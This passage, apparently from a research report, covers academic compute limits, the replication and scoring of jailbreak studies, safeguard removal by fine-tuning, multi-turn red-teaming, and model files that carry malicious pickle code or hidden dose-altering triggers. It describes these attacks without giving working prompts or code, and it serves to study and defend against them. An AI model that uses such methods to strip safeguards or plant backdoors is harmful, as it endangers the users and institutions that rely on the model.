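*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not link several machines for one job. A single machine usually holds no more than eight accelerators, so the researchers in that 41% could not have run a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, however many machines their university owned.

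Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a desktop card with 24 GB of memory at $1,300, and that of an A100, a data-centre accelerator with 80 GB, at $19,000. A team could run Larch on the desktop card. At those prices, the 27 A100s needed for a model the size of Large 4 would cost $513,000, excluding the machines that house them, and the 210 needed for full fine-tuning would cost about $4 million.

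The fifty volunteers, reached through personal contacts, Twitter and Slack, are a small and perhaps unrepresentative group, but larger studies give similar results. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others adapt.) The median paper used four GPUs, but only about one paper in six gave a number, and those numbers are often too low. The study also surveyed 229 first authors, and for 65 of the 140 papers it could check, the author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated.

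The most recent count, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), covers 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, 36% used one or two, and only 12% used nine or more. Researchers' computing power still grew, mainly through newer chips and more use of three to eight GPUs together. The median paper's hardware was almost 14 times as powerful in 2025 as in 2020.

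Researchers differ widely in their access to GPUs, which an average doesn't show. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 229 people from universities and companies reported how many GPUs they had access to. Fifteen of them had 86% of the total.

### Public and shared computing

Calls for a government-funded computing cloud for academics go back at least to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). The United States now has a pilot version, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

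A NAIRR award lasts much longer with a small model. The 10,000 GPU hours that Florida Atlantic University received could run a trillion-parameter model on 27 accelerators for about 15 days, or a seven-billion-parameter model on one accelerator for nearly 14 months.

NAIRR's future is uncertain. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service, but the programme still has no permanent status, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. A Senate bill would make it permanent, but similar efforts have so far failed, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. ACCESS, NSF's older scheme for sharing research computers, is also in doubt because its current award ends in 2027. Use of national computing resources has been uneven. Allen and Taufer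 report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users between 2014 and 2023.

NSF also plans to spend $100 million on up to ten regional AI hubs. It intends to pay for coordination and training, while universities, states, companies and philanthropies pool their resources to provide the computing.

A few universities offer much more. Harvard's Kempner Institute lets faculty compete for up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, a scale it says they could not otherwise get. If each GPU has 80 GB of memory, 64 are enough to run a model the size of Large 4, but full fine-tuning would need more than three times as many. Texas A&M's new supercomputer has nearly 760 GPUs. Nvidia, which supplied the technology, says the machine was the top academic supercomputer on a June 2026 ranking. It serves a whole university system, and one full fine-tuning job on a model of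 that size would occupy more than a quarter of its GPUs.

Researchers can also share a loaded model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes a service that keeps large open-weight models running and lets many people experiment on the same copy. A user writes a short program to read or alter the model's internal activity, and the service returns the results. This could spread the cost of 27 accelerators over dozens of projects. Sharing would save less on a tampering evaluation that changes all the weights, because that needs its own copy.

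### Which models safety researchers choose

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also examined 184 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability overlaps with safety research, and their survey is the closest thing to a count of the models in safety papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, even though much more capable open-weight models were already available.

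Individual safety papers show a similar preference:

- *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024) tested five open models, all with 6.7 billion parameters.
- *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), on how refusals work in different languages, used three models with seven to nine billion.
- *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) used models with one to seven billion.

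These examples cannot show how common the practice is. Hao and colleagues found that Llama was the most frequently used model family in foundation-model research generally. Llama is also prominent in work on safeguard removal, including the main experiment by Che and colleagues.

Researchers do test very large models when they only need the models' outputs. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a jailbreak benchmark, covers nine closed models, including GPT-5, but only five open ones. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* ran models with fewer than eight billion parameters on a free Google GPU and queried larger ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, through online services that host them.

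The memory barrier therefore matters most for experiments that alter a model or look inside it. Open weights make these experiments possible, but most academics cannot afford to run them on the largest models, which weakens the claim that releasing weights brings wide scrutiny. Commercial fine-tuning services lower the barrier for the models they support, and some developers offer credits for these services as grants.

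### Reasons other than cost

Memory limits explain why academics avoid trillion-parameter models better than they explain why academics choose models with eight billion parameters over those with 70 billion. Four A100s have 320 GB of memory between them, enough to run a 70-billion-parameter model without compression and to fine-tune part of it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider models of up to 70 billion parameters feasible for laboratories with such chips. But a model ten times as large needs roughly ten times as much computation per word, so the same four chips can run only about a tenth as many experiments in the same time.

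Researchers also want results they can compare with earlier ones. The 2025 defence paper *Forewarned is Forearmed* justifies its choice of Llama and Qwen models by their popularity, their low training costs, and the need for comparable and reproducible results. If ten earlier papers tested their defences on the same Llama model, the eleventh group has good reason to use it too, even if it has a large budget.

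Good tools also attract researchers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* relies on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. A public set already covered all 42 layers of the study's Gemma model, but the researchers had to train 60 autoencoders of their own for the Llama and Qwen models.

Permissive licences may explain why researchers choose a particular model family, but they explain little about which size they choose. Meta offered *Llama 2* (2023) for research and commercial use in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so a researcher who picked the smallest probably did so for a reason other than the licence.

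Small models can also be the right ones to study. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* chose them because universities and small companies run them on their own hardware. The hospital considering Larch-Clinic needs tests of that model, and a study of a trillion-parameter model would be a poor substitute.

Academic rewards give researchers only a weak reason to use larger models. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020–2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the computing capacity but only 27–32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Hao and colleagues also found that papers with more computing power tended to receive more citations, but neither study shows that the hardware caused the difference. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,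 concluded from its survey of AI researchers that computing power is not an all-purpose means of progress. The respondents who already used the most computing power were also the most worried about not having enough.

Awards of computing time could help to separate these explanations. If researchers moved from models with eight billion parameters to models with 70 billion or more after receiving a large NAIRR allocation, cost had probably kept them on the smaller ones. If they instead ran more experiments on the same small models, comparability and tools would look more important.

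### Do findings carry over to larger models?

Some studies include large models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* covers Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and reports that safeguards could be removed at every size with relatively little compute. A researcher who had tested only the small models would have correctly predicted this result for the large ones.

The researchers estimated each model's dangerous capability by multiplying how often it complied with dangerous requests by its score on a test of related knowledge. With safeguards in place, the estimate was low for almost every model because the models usually refused. Without safeguards, the estimate rose with model size because larger models knew more. Testing the models only with safeguards in place would therefore have understated how dangerous the larger ones were without them.

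The gap between safeguarded and stripped models therefore widened with scale. The evidence comes from only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering. The measure is also indirect, because the knowledge questions were harmless, and it may overstate how much a model could help in a real attack. But the pattern is plausible, and Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the gap before deciding how large a model to train. They add that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Cost therefore limits attackers as well as academics, and misuse of these models is more likely to come from well-resourced groups.

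Fine-tuning that removed safeguards usually made a model's answers to harmless questions worse, but the damage was smaller in larger models. Experiments on small models alone would therefore overestimate how much answer quality an attacker loses by removing safeguards.

Whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on the attacker as well as the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings, and measured capability by scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A laboratory that can run only a small attacker model may therefore fail to break a large model that a stronger attacker could break.

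Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve relating capability to attack success using results for the open-weight Qwen2.5 family, and it closely matched the results for much more capable closed models that they had left out of the fitting. A single success rate from a small model would have been far less useful, because it would not show how the rate changes as the gap between attacker and target grows.

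Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than expected for their capability, perhaps because of unusually heavy safety training. One was the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the release that Che and colleagues' 65 models came from. Many papers use this model to keep their results comparable, but it may be atypical, at least in its resistance to this kind of attack.

Comparisons between sizes can also mislead for technical reasons. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* ran compressed versions of the small models in the researchers' own session and used outside services for the large ones. The small Llama models also came from a different generation than the large one. The researchers acknowledge that these differences are confounded with size, so a gap in jailbreak rates might come from compression, the service or the newer training.

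### The case for small models

The 27 accelerators that hold a single trillion-parameter model could run 27 separate experiments on a seven-billion-parameter model. Repeating experiments matters because results can vary between runs, as they did in repeated attacks on TAR. Running five full fine-tuning attempts at once takes about ten accelerators for a seven-billion-parameter model and 1,050 for a 1.05-trillion-parameter model.

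Low costs also let more groups check a result. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that research would be more competitive and diverse if small groups could run controlled experiments, which change one thing at a time. Their example is CLIP, an influential image model from 2021. Researchers at first credited its success largely to its training objective, and about three years passed before more controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

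Most outsiders can test some defences only on small models. Testing a defence that filters training data, for example, means training a model from scratch twice, once with the filter and once without. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100s would take 18 days to train Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters, and 170 days to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. A university team with that hardware could train both versions of the smaller model in about five weeks, but both versions of the larger one would take most of a year, which is longer than the typical project in Hao and colleagues' study.

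This defence of small models is strongest for questions about mechanisms, such as whether a safeguard erases knowledge or only hides it, and weakest for questions about what a model stripped of its safeguards could help someone do. Researchers can combine small and large models by measuring a trend across several small models from one family, predicting the result for a large one, and then running a single test to check the prediction. A university team could measure the trend on its own four GPUs and save a scarce award of computing time for the test on the large model.

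## Repeated tests: do safety findings replicate, and how long do they last?

Small open-weight models are cheap enough to run that several groups can test the same one. Researchers who repeated published attacks usually got similar success rates when they kept the original scoring method, and often much lower rates when they changed it. There is less evidence on whether findings also hold for a model's successor or its derivatives.

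Suppose a laboratory reports that an attack gets Larch, the invented chat model, to answer 40% of harmful requests. A second laboratory could repeat the test on the same model file and check whether it gets 40% again. It could also score the answers by another method to see how many were harmful, or try the attack on Larch 2, the model's successor, or on Larch-Clinic. The second laboratory can get 40% again and still find that fewer of the answers were harmful and that the attack doesn't work on the other models.

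### Running the same test again

Open weights make it easier to repeat a test because the file stays the same. A developer can change a hosted model without telling anyone, so later testers may measure a different model under the same name. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of GCG, the automated attack that adds text to a request. After researchers released a collection of successful attack prompts, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's hosted GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. When the researchers ran models themselves, the only randomness came from GPU calculations and was usually negligible.

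The same model file can still give different answers to the same request, because chat software often picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests without using any attack. When they took one answer per request, the AI model used as a judge classified none as harmful. They then took 100 answers per request at the same temperature, which is the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. Half of the requests produced at least one answer that the judge classified as harmful.

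Repetition alone can cause a rise like this. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.99^K, or about 60% for 90 attempts. Two laboratories can therefore report very different results for the same model because one made more attempts.

The software that runs a model may matter too. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares several such programs and warns that their optimizations can alter a model's behaviour. A model could pass its developer's safety tests but behave differently on a company's high-speed servers. Compression changes the numbers in the model file itself, so a hobbyist's quantized copy of Larch needs its own test.

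One large set of repeated tests suggests that published jailbreak success rates replicate fairly well. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI coding agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks and tested each one under its inventors' conditions, with the same judge where feasible. The new success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above, but the average gap, ignoring direction, was only 5.7 points.

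The procedure somewhat favoured agreement with the published results. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, an agent looked for errors and tried to fix them, but it did not do this for attacks that scored higher than published. The team also considered only papers that used one of two common sets of harmful requests. Even so, the results count against the suspicion that jailbreak researchers often publish numbers nobody else can reproduce.

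### Scoring the answers another way

A jailbreak's reported success rate can be reproducible and still exaggerate the danger. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 jailbreak methods on three models with 313 harmful requests. Many earlier researchers had counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse. The paper's new scoring method, StrongREJECT, also measures whether the answer is specific and convincing. The scores were usually well below those in the papers that introduced the attacks. One paper had claimed 43% success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

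Five people rated 1,361 answers to check the scoring methods against human judgment, which used up the project's $2,500 labelling budget. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), searching for refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.01. Once the method existed, running and scoring a dozen attacks cost less than a dollar.

An attacker who tried all 37 methods and kept the best answer to each request would have scored at least 0.95 on every model, so the lower scores did not mean that the models were safe.

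The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the answers in three ways. They searched for refusal phrases, used a classifier trained on human preferences, and had a Qwen3 model follow StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives the share of 150 cases (50 requests to each model) that each method counted as successful.

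| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Two methods ranked translation first, and the third ranked it last. When the researchers read 50 of the translated answers from one model, 31 only turned the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. The researchers had no independent human labels for their own data, so the table alone doesn't show which method was right in each case.

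Two laboratories may disagree even if they use the same judge model, because they may give it different instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge 12 versions of its instructions. The share of answers it labelled harmful changed by up to 24.2 percentage points, and by up to 20.1 points from superficial rewording alone. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different judge models often gave contrasting verdicts on the same input, and that they disagreed more on some safety criteria than on others.

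Other results are more encouraging. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a judge that scored identical answers three times gave nearly the same results each time. *aiXamine* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement between two judges on the summary scores of a suite of tests. But summary scores can match even when judges disagree about individual answers. If two judges each label 10 out of 100 answers as harmful, with no overlap, their totals match but they disagree about 20 answers. That may not matter to a buyer comparing average safety scores, but it would matter to a developer deciding which answers to fix.

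The wording of the test questions can matter as much as the judge's instructions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study in which small formatting changes shifted a Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 points. That study measured general ability, but *EvalSafetyGap* treats it as a reason to check safety tests for the same problem. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested safety directly, using harmful requests in five forms on five models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-V3. It concluded that a single standard wording hides some of the variation.

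### A flaw in the test data

Research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, had a more basic problem because researchers could not easily obtain random samples of texts that a model had and had not seen. Many instead compared older texts, which the model had probably seen, with texts published after its training.

In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested whether text from a model's training data could be told apart from other text without using the model. On a popular set of Wikipedia excerpts, a simple word-counting program scored 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It relied mainly on years such as 2014 and 2023. The attack introduced with this dataset had scored 0.74 on a LLaMA model, but it was unclear how much of its success came from the model's memory and how much from dates.

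Meeus and colleagues then ran several attacks on randomly divided texts. Neither the original methods nor five newer ones did significantly better than guessing. By then, at least ten new methods had relied on the flawed kind of data, and Meeus's own earlier work was among the studies affected.

The random comparison was possible because it used a Pythia model, whose developers had published the weights, the training data and a random set of texts kept out of that data. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on the many open-weight models whose developers release only the weights.

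### How findings age

A finding's shelf life is how long it stays true and useful for the versions people run. Knowing about a flaw in Larch becomes less useful as people move to other files.

A safety finding about one model may not hold for the version that replaces it. Souly and colleagues found that two forms of GCG worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against the newer GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B, perhaps because developers had trained the newer models to resist them. A warning about GCG based on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have misled someone choosing between the newer two.

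A test can also prove too crude or become outdated. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, includes 24 for bomb-making instructions. Policies also change. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses, for example, so a request that once belonged in a test of its rules might no longer belong there. Nguyen and colleagues were still using part of AdvBench in October 2026, and one of their models was Llama 2, from 2023. Familiar tests and models suit a study of scoring methods because earlier results are available for comparison, but they would be a poor basis for choosing a model to install in 2026.

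Finally, users may move to derivatives such as Larch-Clinic, and a good result for Larch may never have been true of those.

One way to measure how long a safety finding lasts is to track the share of users whose copy of the model it still describes. Suppose 10,000 people run Larch when an audit comes out. A year later, 4,000 still run it, 3,500 have moved to Larch 2, and 2,500 use derivatives. The audit is as accurate as before but covers only 40% of users. If a new test gives the same result for Larch-Clinic, a derivative with 1,000 of those users, coverage rises to 50%. Download counts are only a rough substitute for user counts, since one person may download a model many times and others keep using old copies.

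### The case of gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In September, *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported an independent security test of the smaller model. The researchers downloaded it from Hugging Face and ran it on data-centre chips and a desktop graphics card. It resisted standard harmful requests well, but they found five weaknesses, one of which raised the success rate of harmful requests from 3.3% to 44.4%.

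The team did this work for a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests. The team ran out of time to finish one comparison, and some of the results come from only ten runs. The competition produced a quick search for new flaws, which is different from retesting the model a year later.

The original file presumably still has the same weaknesses, unless other software blocks them. Users of a derivative need to test it to find out, because further training may have removed a weakness or made it worse. Later work on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, does not help much. Fang and colleagues included that model among the ten in their standard comparison, and OpenAI's worst-case study also examined it. A second team could check the original findings fairly easily, since the file is public and Lin and colleagues report their main settings.

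Publication delays shorten the time for which a published finding is current. TamperBench took six months to go from preprint to conference, and Meeus and colleagues posted their paper in June 2024 for a conference in 2025. Meanwhile, developers keep releasing models. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 nine months later and Llama 3.1 three months after that. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 came out about seven months apart. A model that is the newest when a paper is submitted may therefore have been superseded by the time of the conference. Preprints spare readers most of this delay, but they appear before peer review.

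### What researchers gain from replication

The replications that got attention usually also contributed something new. Souly and colleagues introduced a scoring method, Fang and colleagues built a system that turns papers into working code, and Meeus and colleagues proposed better ways to test membership inference. This fits the priority rule, under which merely confirming a result earns little credit, so researchers who only want to do that need somewhere else to publish.

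The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has offered one route for replication work since 2018. It began by inviting researchers to pick a paper and try to reproduce it, and some university courses built their teaching around it. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced that the challenge would become an official track at the conference, and acknowledged that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward replications. Researchers must first get a paper accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which reviews submissions all year, and can then present it at NeurIPS in December 2026.

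NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes papers that confirm a result as well as those that fail to reproduce one. The reproducibility track is more open to unsurprising results than the conference's category for negative results, which must contradict a popular belief. But its papers do not count as part of the NeurIPS proceedings, which may matter to a hiring committee. The track covers claims from papers published since 2025. A study of whether a published defence still works on Larch could qualify, but a routine audit of Larch-Clinic probably would not.

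TMLR invites reproducibility studies and awards some papers a reproducibility certification, though replication isn't necessarily the main purpose of a certified paper. In June 2026, TMLR (2026) gave the certification to a paper on backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in the image model CLIP. Publishing in the journal can also lead to a conference slot, since NeurIPS (2026) chose 64 TMLR papers across all subjects for its 2026 journal track.

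Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want conferences to go further and create a track for "refutations and critiques". The track would cover papers with errors and papers whose experiments are reproducible but whose conclusions are misleading. They argue that large machine-learning conferences have no good way to correct the record because they lack editorial boards that could retract or correct a flawed paper. Critics often turn to blogs and social media instead. Even a peer-reviewed critique may go unnoticed. One reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples received 2% as many citations as the original.

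Under Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal, reviewers would judge a critique by its rigour and by the importance of the work it challenges. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to the separate NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which NeurIPS created after concluding that its main track gave researchers too little reason to work on them.

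Schaeffer and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that conferences already accept important refutations, to which they reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper under criticism. The second is that a special track might attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope strict standards would keep out. The third is that refutations can be wrong. For example, critics of one defence against adversarial examples first claimed that it did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. Giving the original authors a say should catch some of these mistakes.

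Schaeffer and colleagues had hoped such criticism would appear at NeurIPS, and their own proposal did in 2025. The reproducibility track that followed in 2026 covers only part of what they proposed.

### Choosing what to repeat

The argument that replicating everything would waste scarce effort assumes that replication takes a lot of work and that people can tell beforehand which facts are established. In its favour, repeating Fang and colleagues' 30 attacks by hand would have taken months and confirmed figures that were mostly about right. Strevens's defence of the priority rule also implies that a second discovery of an established fact adds little.

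Coding agents are making the first assumption less reliable. Fang and colleagues' system took an average of 28 minutes to rebuild an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face began *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), a 19-day drive to reproduce papers from that year's ICML conference. It offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked, and the slots ran out within about two days, according to Hugging Face. Including $4,000 in prizes, also paid in credits, the organizers spent at most $19,000, not counting staff or participants' own costs.

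Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that participants examined 2,226 papers. Credits and prizes came to under $9 per paper. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. It rated 266 papers as fully reproduced. The papers examined covered machine learning in general, and many of the tests were small or lacked materials from the original authors, so the figures do not give a failure rate for safety research.

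Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 of the papers. An expert would have to read the code and decide who was right, and $9 would not pay for much of the expert's time. Cheap agents could therefore increase demand for skilled checking by turning up more disputes.

A simple way to choose which claims to check is to compare the cost of a check with the expected loss to work that depends on the claim. In an invented example, ten teams each plan to spend $15,000 on research that uses a new dataset, and there is a 10% chance that a flaw in it will make their work worthless. The expected loss is $15,000, so a $12,000 check is worthwhile. If only one team plans to use the dataset, the expected loss is $1,500 and the check is too expensive. The flawed membership-inference data would have been a good choice by this standard, since at least ten new methods came to depend on data of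 that kind. An audit of Larch-Clinic might support no later research, and its value would be to the hospitals that use the model.

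## Market evidence: why file scanning finds buyers and behavioural monitoring does not

Companies that use open-weight models have reason to pay for checks that bring researchers little credit. Security firms already sell them scans of model files for malicious code and tests of how a model behaves in a product they are about to launch. There is little sign that anyone pays to monitor the behaviour of derivatives they do not use. The most likely reason is that other people bear most of the harm from those derivatives.

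### How a model file can carry malicious code

Loading a downloaded model can run an attacker's code before anyone asks the model a question. Many model files use pickle, a format from the Python programming language. A pickle file lists instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and an instruction can make Python run almost any command. Suppose an attacker uploads a copy of Larch, the invented chat model, with an extra instruction that opens a connection to the attacker's computer. When a hospital employee loads the file, the command runs with that employee's access to the hospital's systems. The model may then work normally, so nobody notices the attack.

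JFrog, which sells security tools for software developers, once flagged about 100 worrying models on Hugging Face, and about 20% of them opened this kind of connection, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. Other security researchers may have uploaded some of the models as experiments, so the count doesn't show how many criminals were involved.

Safer formats remove much of the risk. A Safetensors file, for example, holds only the weights and a short description of their layout, so it contains no code to run. But a model's page often includes other files, such as Python scripts, and JFrog (2025) warns that configuration files sometimes contain harmful code. JFrog also warns that GGUF files, which are popular for quantized models, can run code when the model answers a request, and that ONNX files can contain an architectural backdoor, an added part of the model's calculations that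 activates during use.

A simple scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and looks for the names of functions that attackers often use. This method can miss malicious files and flag harmless ones. One suspicious function, getattr, fetches part of a program by name. An attacker can use it to get the function that runs system commands, but JFrog points out that ordinary image-recognition models use it harmlessly.

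Attackers can also choose functions that are missing from the list. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a file that uses a standard Python library to overwrite another file on the user's computer. ModelScan, a widely used scanner, did not list that library. Another scanner, ModelTracer, loads the file and records what happens, but did not treat writing files as malicious. The researchers reported both gaps to the scanners' makers.

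They also built a loader that restricts which functions a file may call. It stopped every malicious model in their test, but it also blocked 51 harmless ones, or 20.2%. The restricted loader in PyTorch, a popular library for building models, blocked 95 harmless models.

False alarms are common partly because malicious files are rare. Suppose 100 files in a million are malicious, and a scanner catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false.

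None of these scans tests what a model has learned. Larch-Free, whose uploader trained away its refusals, contains no malicious code and could pass all of them. A version of Larch-Clinic trained to recommend the wrong dose whenever a certain phrase appeared in a letter could pass them too. A scanner may spot an architectural backdoor because the backdoor is an added part, but a learned trigger exists only in billions of ordinary-looking numbers. The hospital would have to run the model to look for the trigger, and its tests might never include the right phrase.

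A "Safe" label on Hugging Face can mislead. The site shows the most severe verdict from any of its scanners. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested malicious files in Skops, a format that none of the scanners supported, and Hugging Face labelled two of the test models "Safe".

### The money behind the scanners

Hugging Face developed its first scanner, Picklescan, with Microsoft. Protect AI, then an independent security company, began scanning the platform's models in October 2024, and JFrog joined in March 2025. On its documentation page *Third-party scanner*, Hugging Face invites other firms to get in touch if they want to provide results. More firms have since entered the field. *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Jiang, 2025) presented a scanner from Socket, a company that checks software packages. Cisco's Cerberus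 service inspects models as they arrive on the platform.

Anyone can see the scan results on Hugging Face for free, but the scanning firms charge for acting on them. Protect AI can automatically block dangerous files for paying customers. JFrog sells a similar service, as well as a catalogue that shows the suspicious code it has extracted from each file. The free scans advertise these products and give the firms a huge collection of files to improve them with.

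Scanning also helped make Protect AI worth buying. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, completed the purchase in July 2025. Its *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report it files with US regulators, gives the final price as $634.5 million. Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) had repeated an early press estimate of about $500 million.

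Only $70 million of that price, or 11%, was for technology that Protect AI had already developed. Palo Alto Networks assigned $515.8 million to goodwill, which it attributes mainly to Protect AI's staff and the benefits of combining the two companies' products. The company now sells model scanning in a package called Prisma AIRS, together with simulated attacks, protection for models in use and security for AI agents. The price therefore doesn't show what file scanning is worth by itself, and the annual report doesn't list sales of Prisma AIRS or its scanner separately.

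### Reports that also advertise a product

Much public information about unsafe open-weight models comes from companies that sell protection against them. Three examples are JFrog's report on its partnership with Hugging Face, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), and *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). *Death by a Thousand Prompts* is a behavioural study of open-weight models by researchers at Cisco, a large maker of network and security products.

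| Report | Method | Headline result | Product promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, March 2025 | Re-examined models that pickle scanners on Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe | More than 96% were false alarms | Blocking of risky downloads; catalogue of suspicious code |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | Scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face | 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models | Guardian, its scanner and blocking service |
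| Chang and colleagues, November 2025 | Attacked eight open-weight models automatically | Conversations succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single prompts | AI Validation, Cisco's testing product |

JFrog's 96% figure comes from its own assessment of competing scanners' alarms. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports independent tests in which JFrog also raised false alarms. The researchers uploaded harmless models with a Lambda layer, a feature that lets a model include Python code. JFrog labelled them "Unsafe", a stronger warning than Protect AI gave.

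Protect AI flags any file that can run code, regardless of intent, because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent. This policy is defensible for a cautious buyer, but it means that not all of the 352,000 issues the company reports are attacks. JFrog has far fewer confirmed discoveries. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that JFrog had found 25 malicious models that earlier scans had missed, at a time when Hugging Face marked more than 28,000 as suspicious.

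Buyers could compare scanners more easily if researchers tested them all on the same files. *DITTO* (2026), an October paper, offers 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models for this purpose. The harmless group includes files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, which makes it a demanding test for false alarms.

Cisco's study examined models' outputs. Chang and colleagues sent each of the eight models 1,024 single prompts from the company's private collection. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo hold conversations with the models, usually of five to ten turns, and adapt its approach to their answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each attack had worked. On average, single prompts succeeded 13% of the time and conversations 64%. Success in conversation ranged from 26% against Google's Gemma-3-1B to 93% against Mistral Large 2.

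Persistence plausibly helps attackers, but these figures are a weak guide to how much. Cisco built the conversations around 96 harmful aims and drew the single prompts from a separate database, so the tests differed in more than the number of turns. The choice of judge may also have affected the results, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues compared ways of scoring jailbreaks. In Cisco's table, conversations succeeded between 1.7 and 8.5 times as often as single prompts, which is narrower than the headline range. Gemma, which has only one billion parameters, may have scored low because it was less able to produce what the attacker wanted. Chang and colleagues suggest that Google's emphasis on safety explains the score.

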